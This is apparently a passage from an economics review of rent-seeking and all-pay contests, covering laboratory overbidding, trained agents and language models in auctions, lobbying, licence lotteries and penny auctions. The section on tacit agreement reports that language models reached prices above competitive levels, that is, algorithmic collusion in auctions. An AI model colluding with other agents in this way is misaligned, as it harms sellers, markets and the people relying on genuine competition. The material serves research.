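Hörisch and Kirchkamp designed their experiment mainly to test the war of attrition. The 282 subjects, at the University of Mannheim, competed in pairs for a prize of 100 over as many as 24 rounds. Each subject paid a fixed amount for every second they stayed in. The computer drew this cost at random each round, between 2.2 and 4.4 in the main version. Subjects knew their own cost but only the range of their opponent's.

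Some pairs watched a clock and their rising costs until one of them pressed a button to stop. Others entered in advance the longest time they were willing to stay, and the computer worked out the result at once. A third group took part in an all-pay auction with the same costs. In equilibrium, total spending is the same in all three versions, at about 81 for each prize of 100. It is below 100 because the bidders' costs are private.

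Takings were 21% below the prediction when subjects watched the clock and 11% below it when they committed to a time in advance. If money costs fell in proportion, two rivals watching the clock spent about 64 in total instead of the predicted 81. In the all-pay auction, takings were only 4% below the prediction, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the shortfall could come from simple errors. Someone who quits too early by mistake shortens the contest, while an opponent who planned to stay too long often wins before doing so. However, Hörisch and Kirchkamp estimated how long people intended to stay, allowing for the winners' unobserved plans, and found that intended bids with the clock were still 18% too low.

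Collusion does not explain it either. Most pairs stayed together for six rounds and might have learned to take turns giving up early, but subjects who met a new opponent every round behaved much the same. Bids also did not move towards the equilibrium with practice. Risk aversion would reduce spending by more in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction at these costs, which fits the results. But it cannot explain why people fought less when they watched a clock than when they committed in advance, since the two versions are strategically identical. Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not resolve this question.

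Unlike most of the experiments that found overbidding, theirs had only two rivals, private costs and, in one version, visible losses that mounted by the second. The all-pay auctions in the same laboratory also had two rivals with private costs, and their revenue was close to the prediction, so the further shortfall in the war of attrition must come from its rules and the clock.

People sometimes hold out longer than theory predicts in contests of endurance. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman studied groups of three in which each person waited for someone else to volunteer for a task that would benefit them all. Everyone knew everyone's costs, and in the only equilibrium consistent with rational play at every stage, one person volunteers at once. Hörisch and Kirchkamp report that the subjects held out for much longer. Immediate exit, which theorists often predict when rivals are visibly unequal,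 may therefore be less common among real people.

### Testing the explanations for overbidding

Mistaken beliefs about the opponents cannot fully explain overbidding in lottery contests. If a rival expects the others to spend S in total on a prize of V, its most profitable spending is √(SV) − S, which is never more than V/4. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, average spending was between 30% and 33% of the prize in all three group sizes, so no belief about the opponents could have made it the most profitable choice. Sheremeta adds that people overbid even when they move second and can see what their opponent has spent.

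Another possibility is that people overrate themselves. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, analyse rivals who overestimate the impact of their own effort. Suppose everyone in a lottery contest for 100 believes that their own money counts double. Two rivals then spend slightly less than they otherwise would, 44 in total instead of 50, because each already expects a two-thirds chance of winning and so has less reason to spend more. Four spend 96 instead of 75, and nine spend 144 instead of 89. Overconfidence can therefore cause overdissipation in large groups, but it wrongly predicts lower spending in pairs. Each rival also still spends at most a quarter of the prize, no matter how overconfident it is.

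People may also misjudge probabilities. In many gambling experiments, they treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Sheremeta calculates that, with the usual estimate of this distortion, each of 15 rivals would spend 7% of the prize instead of 6%. With two rivals, each would spend only 13% instead of 25%, because an even chance of winning seems worse than it is. Actual pairs overbid, so this distortion can't explain their spending without another motive.

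#### Mistakes

Random error is a better explanation for the effect of group size. In the quantal response equilibrium model, people choose profitable bids more often than unprofitable ones but don't always choose the best. The noisier their choices, the closer they come to picking every bid up to their endowment with equal probability. Someone who picked at random would spend half of the endowment on average, however many rivals there were. Each person's spending in the Nash equilibrium falls as the group grows, so errors push actual spending further above it.

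The model also predicts that people will spend less if they have less to spend, even when they can easily afford the equilibrium bid. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with four rivals and a prize of 120, for which each should bid 22.5. Subjects with an endowment of 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those with 40 bid 21.0. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20. But a smaller endowment also limits how much the keenest bidders can spend, so the result does not prove that the subjects were confused.

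The only two studies in Sheremeta's survey that found no significant overbidding both gave subjects less to spend than the prize was worth. In one, people had 20 to spend on a prize of 72 and bid 9.4 on average, below the equilibrium bid of 13.5 and close to the 10 expected from random choice. In the other, by Shogren and Baik, two people with 24 each competed for a prize of 32. They each bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount of 8 on average, compared with the 12 expected from random choice. Hörisch and Kirchkamp note that Shogren and Baik described the contest in terms of expected payoffs, which may have spared subjects the hardest calculation.

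Overbidding also costs an individual little on average. In a contest among four people for a prize of 100, someone who spends 37.5 instead of the equilibrium 18.75 still has an expected profit of 2.5 if the others keep to the equilibrium, compared with 6.25 at the equilibrium bid. Winning rather than losing a round changes the person's result by 100, so a difference of less than 4 in expected profit is very hard to notice.

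People overbid less when an experiment makes the consequences of their bids easier to see. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy compared an ordinary lottery contest with one in which four rivals divided the prize in proportion to their spending. In both, equilibrium spending was 15 each on a prize of 80. Rivals spent an average of 26.2 in the lottery, but came closer to 15 when they shared the prize, and closer still when the cost of large bids rose steeply. Two people deciding together spend about 25% less than one person alone. Information about what everyone else spent also reduces overbidding if the contest lasts as many as 60 rounds.

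Cornes and Hartley proposed this comparison between sharing the prize and awarding it to one winner as a test for loss aversion. Loss-averse rivals should spend less when the winner takes everything, but most of these subjects spent more. Kong found that people who were more averse to losses bid less than others, but still more than the equilibrium amount. Loss aversion helps to explain why some people overbid less than others, but other motives or errors must outweigh its effect.

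#### Pleasure in winning

Sharing the prize also means that nobody wins outright, so it would reduce spending if people enjoyed winning. Sheremeta tested for this enjoyment directly in a 2010 experiment. After 30 rounds of competing in groups of four for a prize of 120, subjects could bid once more for a prize of zero. Anyone interested only in money should have bid nothing, but over 40% spent something. Subjects who bid more for the prize of zero had also tended to bid more for the real prize, with a correlation of 0.31.

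Several other studies have found the same result, though the test has weaknesses. Some subjects may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, and anyone confused about the first 30 rounds could still have been confused in the last one.

Pleasure in winning also doesn't easily explain the effect of group size. If winning itself is worth w to each rival, they behave as if the prize were V + w, and the overbidding rate is w/V. To match the results from Lim and colleagues, the enjoyment of winning a prize of 1,000 would have to be worth 300 against one opponent and 2,300 against eight. A nearly eightfold difference is hard to believe without some role for mistakes, even though beating more people may well be more satisfying.

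#### Spite

Spiteful people are willing to lose money if their opponents lose more. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter measured spite with a separate set of choices and found that spiteful people worked harder in contests, as did people who disliked inequality. Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta estimated that 67% of their subjects cared about doing better than the others and that 51% enjoyed winning. Showing people photographs of their opponents reduced spending. In another study, subjects spent less when computers replaced their opponents and they knew the computers' choices in advance, although this also removed uncertainty about what the opponents would do.

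Spite of this kind can explain only some of the overspending. If every rival in a lottery contest cares only about the difference between its own profit and the average profit of its opponents, each spends V/n and the total is V. Spite this strong could account for most of the results with pairs, but not for groups of four that spend 143% of the prize. To spend more than V in equilibrium, rivals would have to care more about their opponents' losses than about their own gains, or have another reason to overspend.

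Spite and pleasure in winning should also make people fight harder in a war of attrition, but Hörisch and Kirchkamp's subjects gave up early. This makes it hard to treat either motive as a fixed trait that raises spending in every contest. Sheremeta considers the relative importance of the explanations unsettled, partly because the same people may be prone to several of them. Mistakes explain the widest range of results, including the effects of group size and endowment, but the bids for a worthless prize and the separate measurements of spite suggest that motives other than money also matter.

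#### The size and source of the endowment

Chowdhury and Marini confirm an earlier finding that overbidding rises and then falls as the endowment grows. They estimate that it peaks when the endowment is about 1.4 times the prize. If a larger endowment only led to more mistakes, overbidding would keep rising. One interpretation of the fall is that a large endowment feels like wealth, so winning the prize matters less.

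Price and Sheremeta found that subjects spent less when they had earned their endowment before the contest than when the experimenter had given it to them. Subjects also spent less when they received the money in small amounts each round instead of all at once. Neither change affects the equilibrium for people who care only about expected profit, so the high totals in many experiments may partly reflect how freely people spend money they have just been given.

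### Small stakes and short sessions

Hörisch and Kirchkamp paid 1 euro for every 200 units, so the prize of 100 units was worth 50 cents. They expected subjects to earn about 12 euros in a 75-minute session. When a mistake costs a few cents, a subject may sensibly indulge a mild desire to win or a reluctance to think hard about the odds. Such preferences would have little effect on a firm bidding for a licence worth millions.

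Laboratory subjects can also keep spending at a rate that would drive a business out of the market, because the experimenter's endowment covers their losses. In the groups of nine that Lim and colleagues studied, each person spent 326 on average and won 111, a loss of 215. A competitor that started with 1,200 of its own and had no other income would run out after about six such contests. Dissipation rates of nearly 300% are therefore poor estimates of what rivals would spend over the long run if they had to survive on their winnings.

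Sessions of a few dozen rounds leave limited time for learning. In lottery contests, average spending usually falls over the session but is still well above the equilibrium at the end, and longer experiments would be needed to show whether it would eventually fall that far. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in some contests with several stages, such as a tug-of-war, the gap between spending and equilibrium does not shrink.

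The comparisons between treatments are more likely to apply elsewhere than the spending totals are. With the stakes unchanged, adding rivals raised total spending far more than the theory predicts, and dividing the prize in proportion to spending lowered it. How far this extends to agents other than people depends on why they would overbid. Enjoyment of winning and resentment of opponents would not affect a program that maximises expected profit. But a program that learns only from its own wins and losses faces the same problem as the human subjects, because a large overbid reduces its average profit only slightly, while luck changes every result by the full value of the prize. A program that can calculate its expected profit from the contest's rule does not have to learn from experience.

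## Trained bidders and language models in contests

Researchers have only begun to test whether AI agents overspend in contests as people do. The answer depends on how the agents choose their bids. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which people bid against neural networks trained on human play. Language models have competed with each other in all-pay auctions, but researchers have published very little about what the models bid.

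### People against trained agents

For *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom to play a live all-pay auction online. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 were two people and 671 were a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. A click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid, with no upper limit. Only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for 10 seconds. Both players then paid their own last bid, and the higher bidder took the prize.

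As in the dollar auction, the bids can easily exceed the value of the prize. The main difference is that the leader can also raise the bid.

Both agents learned from about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One agent imitated typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out better than average, although its training also kept it close to the imitator. Participants read that this second agent was "trained to play optimally", which describes the aim of the training. Ferraz and Houf know of no equilibrium solution for this repeated auction and do not claim that the agent plays one. The agents did not learn during the session. They never conceded when only one step behind, so a person could win a round against them only by raising again while already ahead.

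The closing price of a round is the winner's last bid. Ferraz and Houf averaged it over the 30 rounds for each pair, and the median pair had an average of 50, or half the prize. The average was above 100 in 14.2% of pairs and at least 200 in 3.8%. Because a few pairs bid so high, the main comparisons use medians. Two people who knew nothing about their opponent had a median price of 56.2, and the other conditions changed it as follows:

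| Condition | Change in median price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faced the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Faced the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Read that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |

In the first round, the median price was about 75 with an agent and 47 between two people, but by the third or fourth round the pairs with an agent had the lower prices. People's own bids added about as much to the price against an agent as against another person, so the lower prices seem to come from the agents' behavior.

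Despite the lower prices, both players finished the session ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Some human pairs reached a truce and took turns winning cheaply. The agents had few examples of this to learn from, because both players had finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs in the training data. Ferraz and Houf therefore attribute the result to their own agents rather than to machines in general. Other researchers have built machines designed to cooperate, and these do sustain cooperation with people.

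The optimising agent earned an average of 171 points over 30 rounds, while the imitator lost 12. But their median results were losses of 85 and 102 points respectively, so both agents lost points in most sessions, and a minority of very profitable sessions pulled up the averages. Training on successful decisions raised the agent's earnings but did not reduce spending in the contest below its level against the imitator.

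The effect of the descriptions is harder to explain, because in a standard contest model a label matters only if it changes what a player expects the opponent to do. Describing the opponent only as "an AI", or as an imitator of humans, had no detectable effect. The two descriptions that did matter changed how often people raised their own bids while ahead, but hardly changed how often they responded when behind. People did not have to believe a label for it to affect them. Of those who read that their opponent was certainly human, 61% guessed afterwards that they had faced an AI.

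Ferraz and Houf assigned the descriptions by session, and some sessions ran weeks apart, so other differences between the sessions may account for part of these effects. The stakes were also very small, since a prize of 100 points was worth 20 pence. Participants with a negative final balance received no bonus, so someone far behind could keep bidding without losing money. This should encourage high bids late in the session, but prices fell over the 30 rounds.

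### From closing prices to total spending

Because the loser also pays, a closing price of 50 can mean a dissipation rate above 50%. Ferraz and Houf do not report total payments and plan to release their data only on publication, but the auction's rules limit what the total can be. The loser's last bid is always at least 5 below the winner's, and it can be much lower because players often raised their own bids while ahead. A pair with an average closing price of 50 therefore spent between 50 and 95 per round.

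By the same reasoning, a pair whose price averaged more than 100 must have spent more than the prize was worth, and a pair whose price averaged 52.5 or less cannot have. At least 14.2% of pairs therefore spent more than the prize on average, and at most half did, since the median was 50.

The agents' own spending can be estimated from their results. The optimising agent won 49.9% of its rounds, earning about 1,497 points over a session. It kept 171, so it must have spent about 1,326, or 44 per round. The imitator won slightly more often and spent about 52 per round. If their human opponents spent the same amounts, the dissipation rates were 88% and 103%, but the opponents may have spent more or less.

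In a single dollar auction with these steps, two bidders following the mixed equilibrium would spend 95 on average for a prize of 100. That figure is a poor benchmark here because players who meet 30 times can also tacitly agree to keep bids low. Without a known equilibrium for the repeated game, the experiment cannot show whether the agents overbid relative to equilibrium.

### Language models in all-pay auctions

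Both of these agents were small networks built for one game. A language model reads the rules as text and replies with a bid, so the same model can enter any contest. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including an all-pay auction. The description of the auction is brief: everyone pays their bid, the winner takes the prize, and the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. It ran for 15 rounds, and the models could see all previous bids.

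Affonso recorded the average bid and its variation in each auction but reports neither the size of the prize nor the bids in the all-pay auction, so the article gives no dissipation rate. Its competitiveness index lies between 0.28 and 0.38 for every model, but the competition category also includes two auctions in which only the winner pays and a game of dividing troops between battlefields, so the index can't substitute for a dissipation rate. The best bid in one of those two auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, is the full value of the prize, while the average bid in an all-pay auction between two equal bidders should be half of it. A model could therefore have a moderate index and still spend far too much in the all-pay auction.

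The design also limits what the unpublished bids could show about the strongest models. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other five times in each game. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, faced only opponents with fixed strategies, and only once each.

The *Model Performance Leaderboard* on the commercial website of the company Atypica lists average all-pay bids of 29.6 for Claude Haiku, 26.2 for Gemini Flash and 34.4 for GPT Mini. According to the company's *Game Theory Lab*, between four and ten players compete for a prize of 100. Four equal bidders should bid 25 each on average. At the listed averages, four bidders would spend between 105 and 138 in total, and larger groups would overspend by more. But the game is a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. The models play invented characters and the game includes a round of discussion,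 so the figures at most justify a controlled test.

### The missing comparison with people

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared language models with people in strategic games. None covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, and no such comparison seems to have appeared since the review came out in May.

In the games researchers have compared, language models generally split money more equally than people do, cooperate more, or choose closer to the equilibrium. Teo's explanation is that models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games from their training data, whereas people have to work out an answer with limited time and memory. If so, language models should overbid much less than people. Four of them in a lottery contest for a prize of 100 would spend about 75 in total, compared with a median of 143 in the human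 experiments.

A version of the group-size experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy would be a good test of whether a language model bids optimally or like a typical person. In the experiment, people each spent about a third of the prize whether they had one opponent or eight. A model that calculates its best bid, or has memorised the formula, should spend 25% of the prize against one opponent and 10% against eight, while a model that reproduces typical human behaviour would spend about the same share in both cases.

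The closest comparison so far gives some reason to doubt that language models are generally good at contests. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (*Not Yet*, 2026) held tournaments in a version of the Colonel Blotto game, where two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips between nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the match goes to the one with more states. Each state is like a small all-pay auction, because trips to a lost state are wasted.

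More than 200 people had submitted strategies by early November 2025. When several popular language models joined, people still took all of the top ten places. People also outperformed the models when the tournament contained equal numbers of each. The models tended to submit simple, stereotyped allocations, while the best human entries concentrated on several states without abandoning the rest. Because unused trips had no value, entrants had no reason to hold any back, so the game tests how well they divide a fixed budget but not how much they would choose to spend.

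Language models may also adjust less than people do over a series of contests. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had versions of Qwen 2.5 play a game in which players can contribute to a shared fund. People's contributions fall over ten rounds as they learn that others contribute less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. If models behaved this way in contests, any initial overbidding would persist, whereas people's spending usually falls somewhat with practice. The models were small and the game was not a contest, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

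### Tacit agreement in ordinary auctions

Language models that compete repeatedly might also learn to restrain their bids together and so spend less than the equilibrium amount. The evidence comes mostly from ordinary auctions, in which only the winner pays.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models available in March 2024. According to Teo's review, the models reached prices and profits above the competitive level. In the auctions, the wording of the bidders' instructions affected how much of the prize's value they kept, even though the rules stayed the same. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly a warning that wording can change how hard a model competes.

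Experimenters therefore have to control for wording. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes a suitable design for auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Three language models bid against each other, and only the explanation of the rules changes between treatments. The same design would work for an all-pay auction, where it would show how much of any overspending comes from the explanation and how much from the contest itself.

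Restraint may depend heavily on which model is bidding. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The two models faced different sets of opponents, which accounts for some of the gap. But when its opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. Two rivals like Claude Opus 4.6 might well share a prize without spending much on it, while two like GPT-5 Nano probably would not. Cooperation rates also changed between versions from the same developer, so a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor.

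Some models stop cooperating when they know that a game is about to end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in the ninth round but in none in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of games in the last round. If a tacit agreement to bid low works the same way, rivals like Gemini 3 Pro would keep to it in their last contest only if they didn't know it was the last.

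Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found less restraint in a harsher game. In each period, two copies of a language model each chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. When they knew it was set to last ten periods, every game ended in an attack. Public messages between the models reduced the share to 42.5%, even though neither side had to keep its promises.

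These results may differ from Affonso's partly because the victim of an attack in this game has no later round to retaliate. Contests for a single large prize are more like Chupilkin's game, and a series of small contests is more like Affonso's. Neither study measured spending on a prize, so they show when models restrain themselves but not how much money that restraint would save.

### What changes when losers pay

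Ordinary auctions are a good guide to whether bidders can sustain an agreement in all-pay contests. Suppose two bidders both value a prize at 100 and know it. Competition leaves them no expected profit in either format, so they gain as much from an agreement, and lose as much if it breaks down, in one as in the other. A one-half chance of meeting again is therefore enough to sustain equal sharing in both.

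The correct bids differ, however. When values are private, a bidder in an all-pay auction should multiply its ordinary sealed bid by its chance of winning. A bidder that neglects this step because it has learned the ordinary rule spends too much, as these totals show for values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100:

| Bidders | Correct total in an all-pay auction | Total if all use the ordinary rule | Winner's average value |
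|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| 10 | 82 | 450 | 91 |

In an ordinary auction with ten bidders, the usual rule is to bid 90% of one's value, which is safe because only the winner pays. If all ten follow the same rule in an all-pay auction, together they spend almost five times what the prize is worth to the winner. A model's success in ordinary auctions is therefore no evidence that it would avoid overdissipation.

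Risk aversion can also have opposite effects in ordinary sealed auctions and all-pay auctions. According to Teo's review, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* found that GPT-4 bid much as risk-averse people do. Risk-averse bidders bid more than others in an ordinary sealed auction, because they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, but they spend less on average in an all-pay auction for a monetary prize of known value.

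The same study found that GPT-4 suffered from the winner's curse, which affects bidders who are unsure what a prize is worth. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most, and so often pays too much. In an ordinary auction only the winner loses money, but if the losers also pay, everyone who was too optimistic loses money.

Ordinary sealed auctions also cannot reproduce the trap in Ferraz and Houf's experiment. A losing bidder in an ordinary auction pays nothing, so it has no losses to recover by bidding more. In the live all-pay auction, each bid raised the amount a bidder would lose by conceding, and some pairs repeatedly spent more than the prize was worth.

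## Field measurements: licences, lobbying, penny auctions and Bitcoin mining

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to estimate both the value of the prize and how much the rivals spent, including those who lost. Errors in one estimate can add to errors in the other. If rivals spent a total of between 40 and 60 on a prize worth between 100 and 200, the dissipation rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

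Rivals often have reasons to hide their spending. Hillman and Long note that people who win a privilege generally credit their own effort and competence, and may deny that anyone competed for it. Economists have therefore looked for indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a capital city, or the number of expensive restaurants and golf courses. These may indicate that people are competing for favours, but they do not measure how much people spend on any particular one.

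The value of the prize is also uncertain because rivals decide how much to spend based on what they expect to win, while an investigator often knows only what the winner eventually got. Suppose rivals spend 90 on a licence they expect to be worth 100, and it turns out to be worth 300. The investigator would measure dissipation at 30%, although the rivals spent 90% of the value they expected.

### Cellular licence lotteries

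In the 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, had to award two cellular telephone licences in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets and assigned the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) explains that each citizen could enter once per market. Applicants had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a network, so firms known as application mills prepared engineering and financial documents for them.

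The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 284 for each licence. Drawing on his 1993 study with Robert Michaels, Hazlett reports that applicants probably spent between $500 million and $1 billion in total. That is $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

This contest was a raffle in which each person could buy only one ticket per market. In Tullock's lottery contest, rivals hold back because buying another ticket lowers the chances of the tickets they already have, but nobody in this raffle had that reason to hold back. If anyone can enter, people should keep applying until the cost of an application equals its expected winnings, so dissipation should be full.

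The dissipation rate seems to have been much lower. Hazlett estimates that giving the licences away cost the Treasury several times what the applicants spent. If that loss is a fair measure of the licences' value and "several" means three to five, the rate was between 20% and 33%. If the loss was four times the spending, each dollar spent on applications won $4 on average, and people should have kept entering until there were over 1,100 applications per licence.

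Risk may have discouraged some potential applicants. The average application had a one in 284 chance of winning. Entering all 704 lottery markets would have brought two or three wins on average, but would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, at $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Many people may not have known about the lotteries or how easily they could resell a licence.

Applicants may also have expected the licences to be worth less than the later estimate. If they expected half as much, the dissipation rate would be between 40% and 67%. Spending left out of the calculation, such as applicants' own time, would raise the rate further. But the application mills' profits were a transfer from applicants, so the waste was smaller than total spending.

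According to the US Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997), many lottery winners quickly sold their licences for large profits, which attracted speculators. Hazlett considers the spending on lottery applications clearly wasteful because of this resale. Since later sales reassigned the licences, the spending did little to put them in better hands.

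In 1993 Congress allowed the FCC to auction many kinds of licence. Winning bids had passed $20 billion by April 1996, though some winners later defaulted. The Congressional Budget Office expected that having to pay would deter speculators. An auction turns much of the cost of applying into a payment to the government, as Posner had argued for television licences.

### Lobbying and the Tullock paradox

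Spending on lobbying usually looks small beside the value of the policies at stake. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, because it puzzled Tullock that people did not compete harder for such valuable favours. Works on the puzzle include a 2003 study by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, cited in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021). *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reviews attempts to measure the cost of rent seeking and concludes that dissipation is far from complete in the studies that examine it.

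Researchers can add up the lobbying fees and political contributions that the law requires people to disclose, then compare them with the profits or public money that a policy provides. If officials always favour the biggest spender, lobbying resembles an all-pay auction, in which equal rivals should together spend the full value of the prize. If luck and other considerations matter more, it resembles a lottery contest, in which two equal rivals should together spend half that value. Spending equal to 1% of the prize would be far below both predictions.

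#### Unrecorded spending and overstated prizes

Some spending never appears in the records. Hillman and Long describe how politicians create privileges for votes as well as contributions, and how junior officials in corrupt bureaucracies pass part of their bribes to their superiors. Leppälä notes that indirect estimates of spending are consistently higher than direct ones. However, if disclosed outlays are 1% of the prize, lobbyists would have to spend another 49 times what they disclose for the total to reach 50%. That seems possible where bribery is routine, but it is hard to believe that reporting rules elsewhere miss 98% of spending.

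The prize may also be much smaller than the policy's budget suggests. Tullock pointed out that democratic governments often can't hand money directly to a favoured group because voters would object, so they choose less visible and less efficient methods. In one of his examples, a city pays bus drivers to run nearly empty buses. If that costs the public 100 and makes the drivers 20 better off, the prize is 20. If the drivers spend 10 to obtain it, the dissipation rate is 50%, although their spending is only 10% of the policy's cost.

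A favour that may soon disappear is worth less too. Suppose a tariff brings an industry 10 a year and the industry discounts future income at 10% a year. A permanent tariff would be worth 100. If the tariff has about a 20% chance each year of being removed by a new government, its value falls to about 33.

Sometimes only part of a policy's value is in dispute. If a subsidy would survive with 95% probability without any lobbying, its supporters can raise that probability by at most five percentage points. If the subsidy is worth 100 to them, they have no reason to spend more than 5 in total.

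#### Policies with several winners

Lobbying groups often want different things, such as a tariff on steel and a subsidy for farmers, and a government can grant both. Leppälä calls such rents partially exclusive because policymakers still compare how hard each group has lobbied.

In Leppälä's model, each of n groups seeks its own favour, worth R. A group's performance depends on its spending and on luck. It wins if its performance is more than a fraction α of the best performance among the other groups. With suitable assumptions about luck, group i wins with probability

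pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + α × the sum of the other groups' xʳ)

When α is 1, this is Tullock's contest and there is one winner. As α falls, more groups win. In the symmetric equilibrium, each group spends

x = rα(n − 1)R / (α(n − 1) + 1)²

For ten groups seeking favours worth 100 each, with r = 1, this gives:

| α | Average number of winners | Total spending | Expected value of favours granted | Dissipation rate |
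|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 1/9 | 5 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 76 | 917 | 8% |

When half of the groups can expect to win, they spend 250 in total, far more than when only one can win. The dissipation rate is lower only because the government grants much more, so a low rate can accompany a large total waste. Leppälä shows that total spending is highest when half of the groups can expect to win, so a policymaker who benefits from lobbying would want about half to succeed.

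In Leppälä's model, when r is 1, the dissipation rate equals the proportion of groups that win nothing, so a rate of 1% would require 99 of every 100 groups to succeed. Partial exclusivity can therefore explain a moderate shortfall in spending, but it can explain tiny outlays only if almost every group succeeds. Otherwise, groups must have some other reason to spend little. Leppälä doubts that researchers could observe α or lobbying performance directly, which makes the model hard to test.

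Rivals can also share a single prize, such as a public budget. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, assume that each rival receives a share equal to its share of all spending, and that extra money from the budget becomes less valuable to a rival as it receives more. If n equal rivals divide a budget Z and their costs are proportional to effort, the dissipation rate is

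((n − 1)/n) × v′(Z/n)

where v′(Z/n) is the value to a rival of one more unit when it already receives an equal share. Suppose two rivals value their shares at the square root of the amount. A budget of 2 leads to a dissipation rate of 25%, and a budget of 200 to one of 2.5%. For a budget of 0.08, the rate is 125%.

This could help explain why people overspend on small laboratory prizes and underspend on large political ones. The model fits best when rivals have limited uses for what they win, as a government department might for its budget. It is less convincing for a company, whose owners can usually spend an extra dollar of profit on anything. Dickson and colleagues also question whether the usual dissipation rate makes sense when money has diminishing value. They propose measuring the share of the greatest possible total benefit that rivals lose, which can't exceed 100% on average.

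#### Free riding within groups

A tariff benefits every producer in an industry, including those that didn't pay to lobby for it, so each producer prefers to let the others pay. Hillman and Long report that Tullock gave this as another reason for low spending.

The effect can be very large. Suppose two industries compete in a lottery contest for a policy worth V to whichever wins, and each consists of m equal firms that decide separately how much to contribute. A firm pays the full cost of its contribution but receives only V/m if its industry wins. It therefore contributes as if the prize were V/m, and total spending by both industries is

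V / (2m)

The dissipation rate is 50% with one firm on each side, 5% with ten and 1% with fifty. But if one firm on each side would receive half of the industry's benefit, that firm would act as if the prize were V/2. The others would leave the lobbying to it, and the rate would be 25%.

Free riding therefore predicts more spending relative to the prize in industries with one or two dominant firms, or with associations that can collect dues from every member. It can't explain low relative spending when a single firm lobbies for a privilege that only it would receive, such as an exclusive contract.

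#### Access without much influence

Lobbying may buy a meeting with an official without greatly changing the decision, which corresponds to a low r in Tullock's rule. For two equal rivals together to spend 1% of the prize, r would have to be 0.02. Doubling one side's spending would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.3%, so neither side would have much reason to spend more.

If lobbying has limited influence on decisions, that could explain the low totals without any hidden spending. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from free riding, since both reduce what a firm gains from its last dollar of lobbying. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the outcome changes when one side spends more for reasons unrelated to its chance of success. Simply comparing spending with outcomes is misleading, because firms may spend most on the decisions they are most likely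 to lose, or only on those they are likely to win.

The effects of free riding and overstated prizes also multiply. Suppose a policy costs the public 100 but is worth only 50 to the industry that benefits, because the government delivers the money inefficiently. If two industries of ten equal firms compete for it, they spend only 2.5 in total. An investigator who took the policy's full cost as the prize would measure dissipation at 2.5%, even though every firm had acted rationally and disclosed all its spending. These two effects can account for much of the paradox. Limited influence is needed most to explain cases where a single firm has a lot to gain and still spends little.

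A policy can waste society's resources even when little is spent on lobbying for it. In the bus example, drivers may spend almost nothing on lobbying, but the city still wastes fuel and working hours on buses that few people use.

### Penny auctions

In a penny auction, people pay a fee each time they bid. Swoopo, a website founded in Germany in 2005, usually charged American bidders 75 cents a bid. Each bid added time to a countdown and, in most auctions, raised the item's price by 15 cents. Whoever had bid last when the countdown ended won the item and paid its final price. Swoopo kept all the fees, including the winner's.

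A penny auction resembles a war of attrition, because bidders pay to keep the contest going and win when everyone else stops. But only one person pays at a time, and anyone can stop bidding for a while and return later, so the winner may not have spent the most. In one auction for an iPad, the winner placed 70 bids and paid $117.47 in total, about 2% of the $4,937.72 the website collected.

#### What the bidders should spend

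Suppose the item is worth v to everyone, each bid costs c and raises the price by k, and bidders have already placed t bids. A person who places the next bid wins if nobody responds. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance h that nobody responds must make bidding exactly break even, so

h = c / (v − tk)

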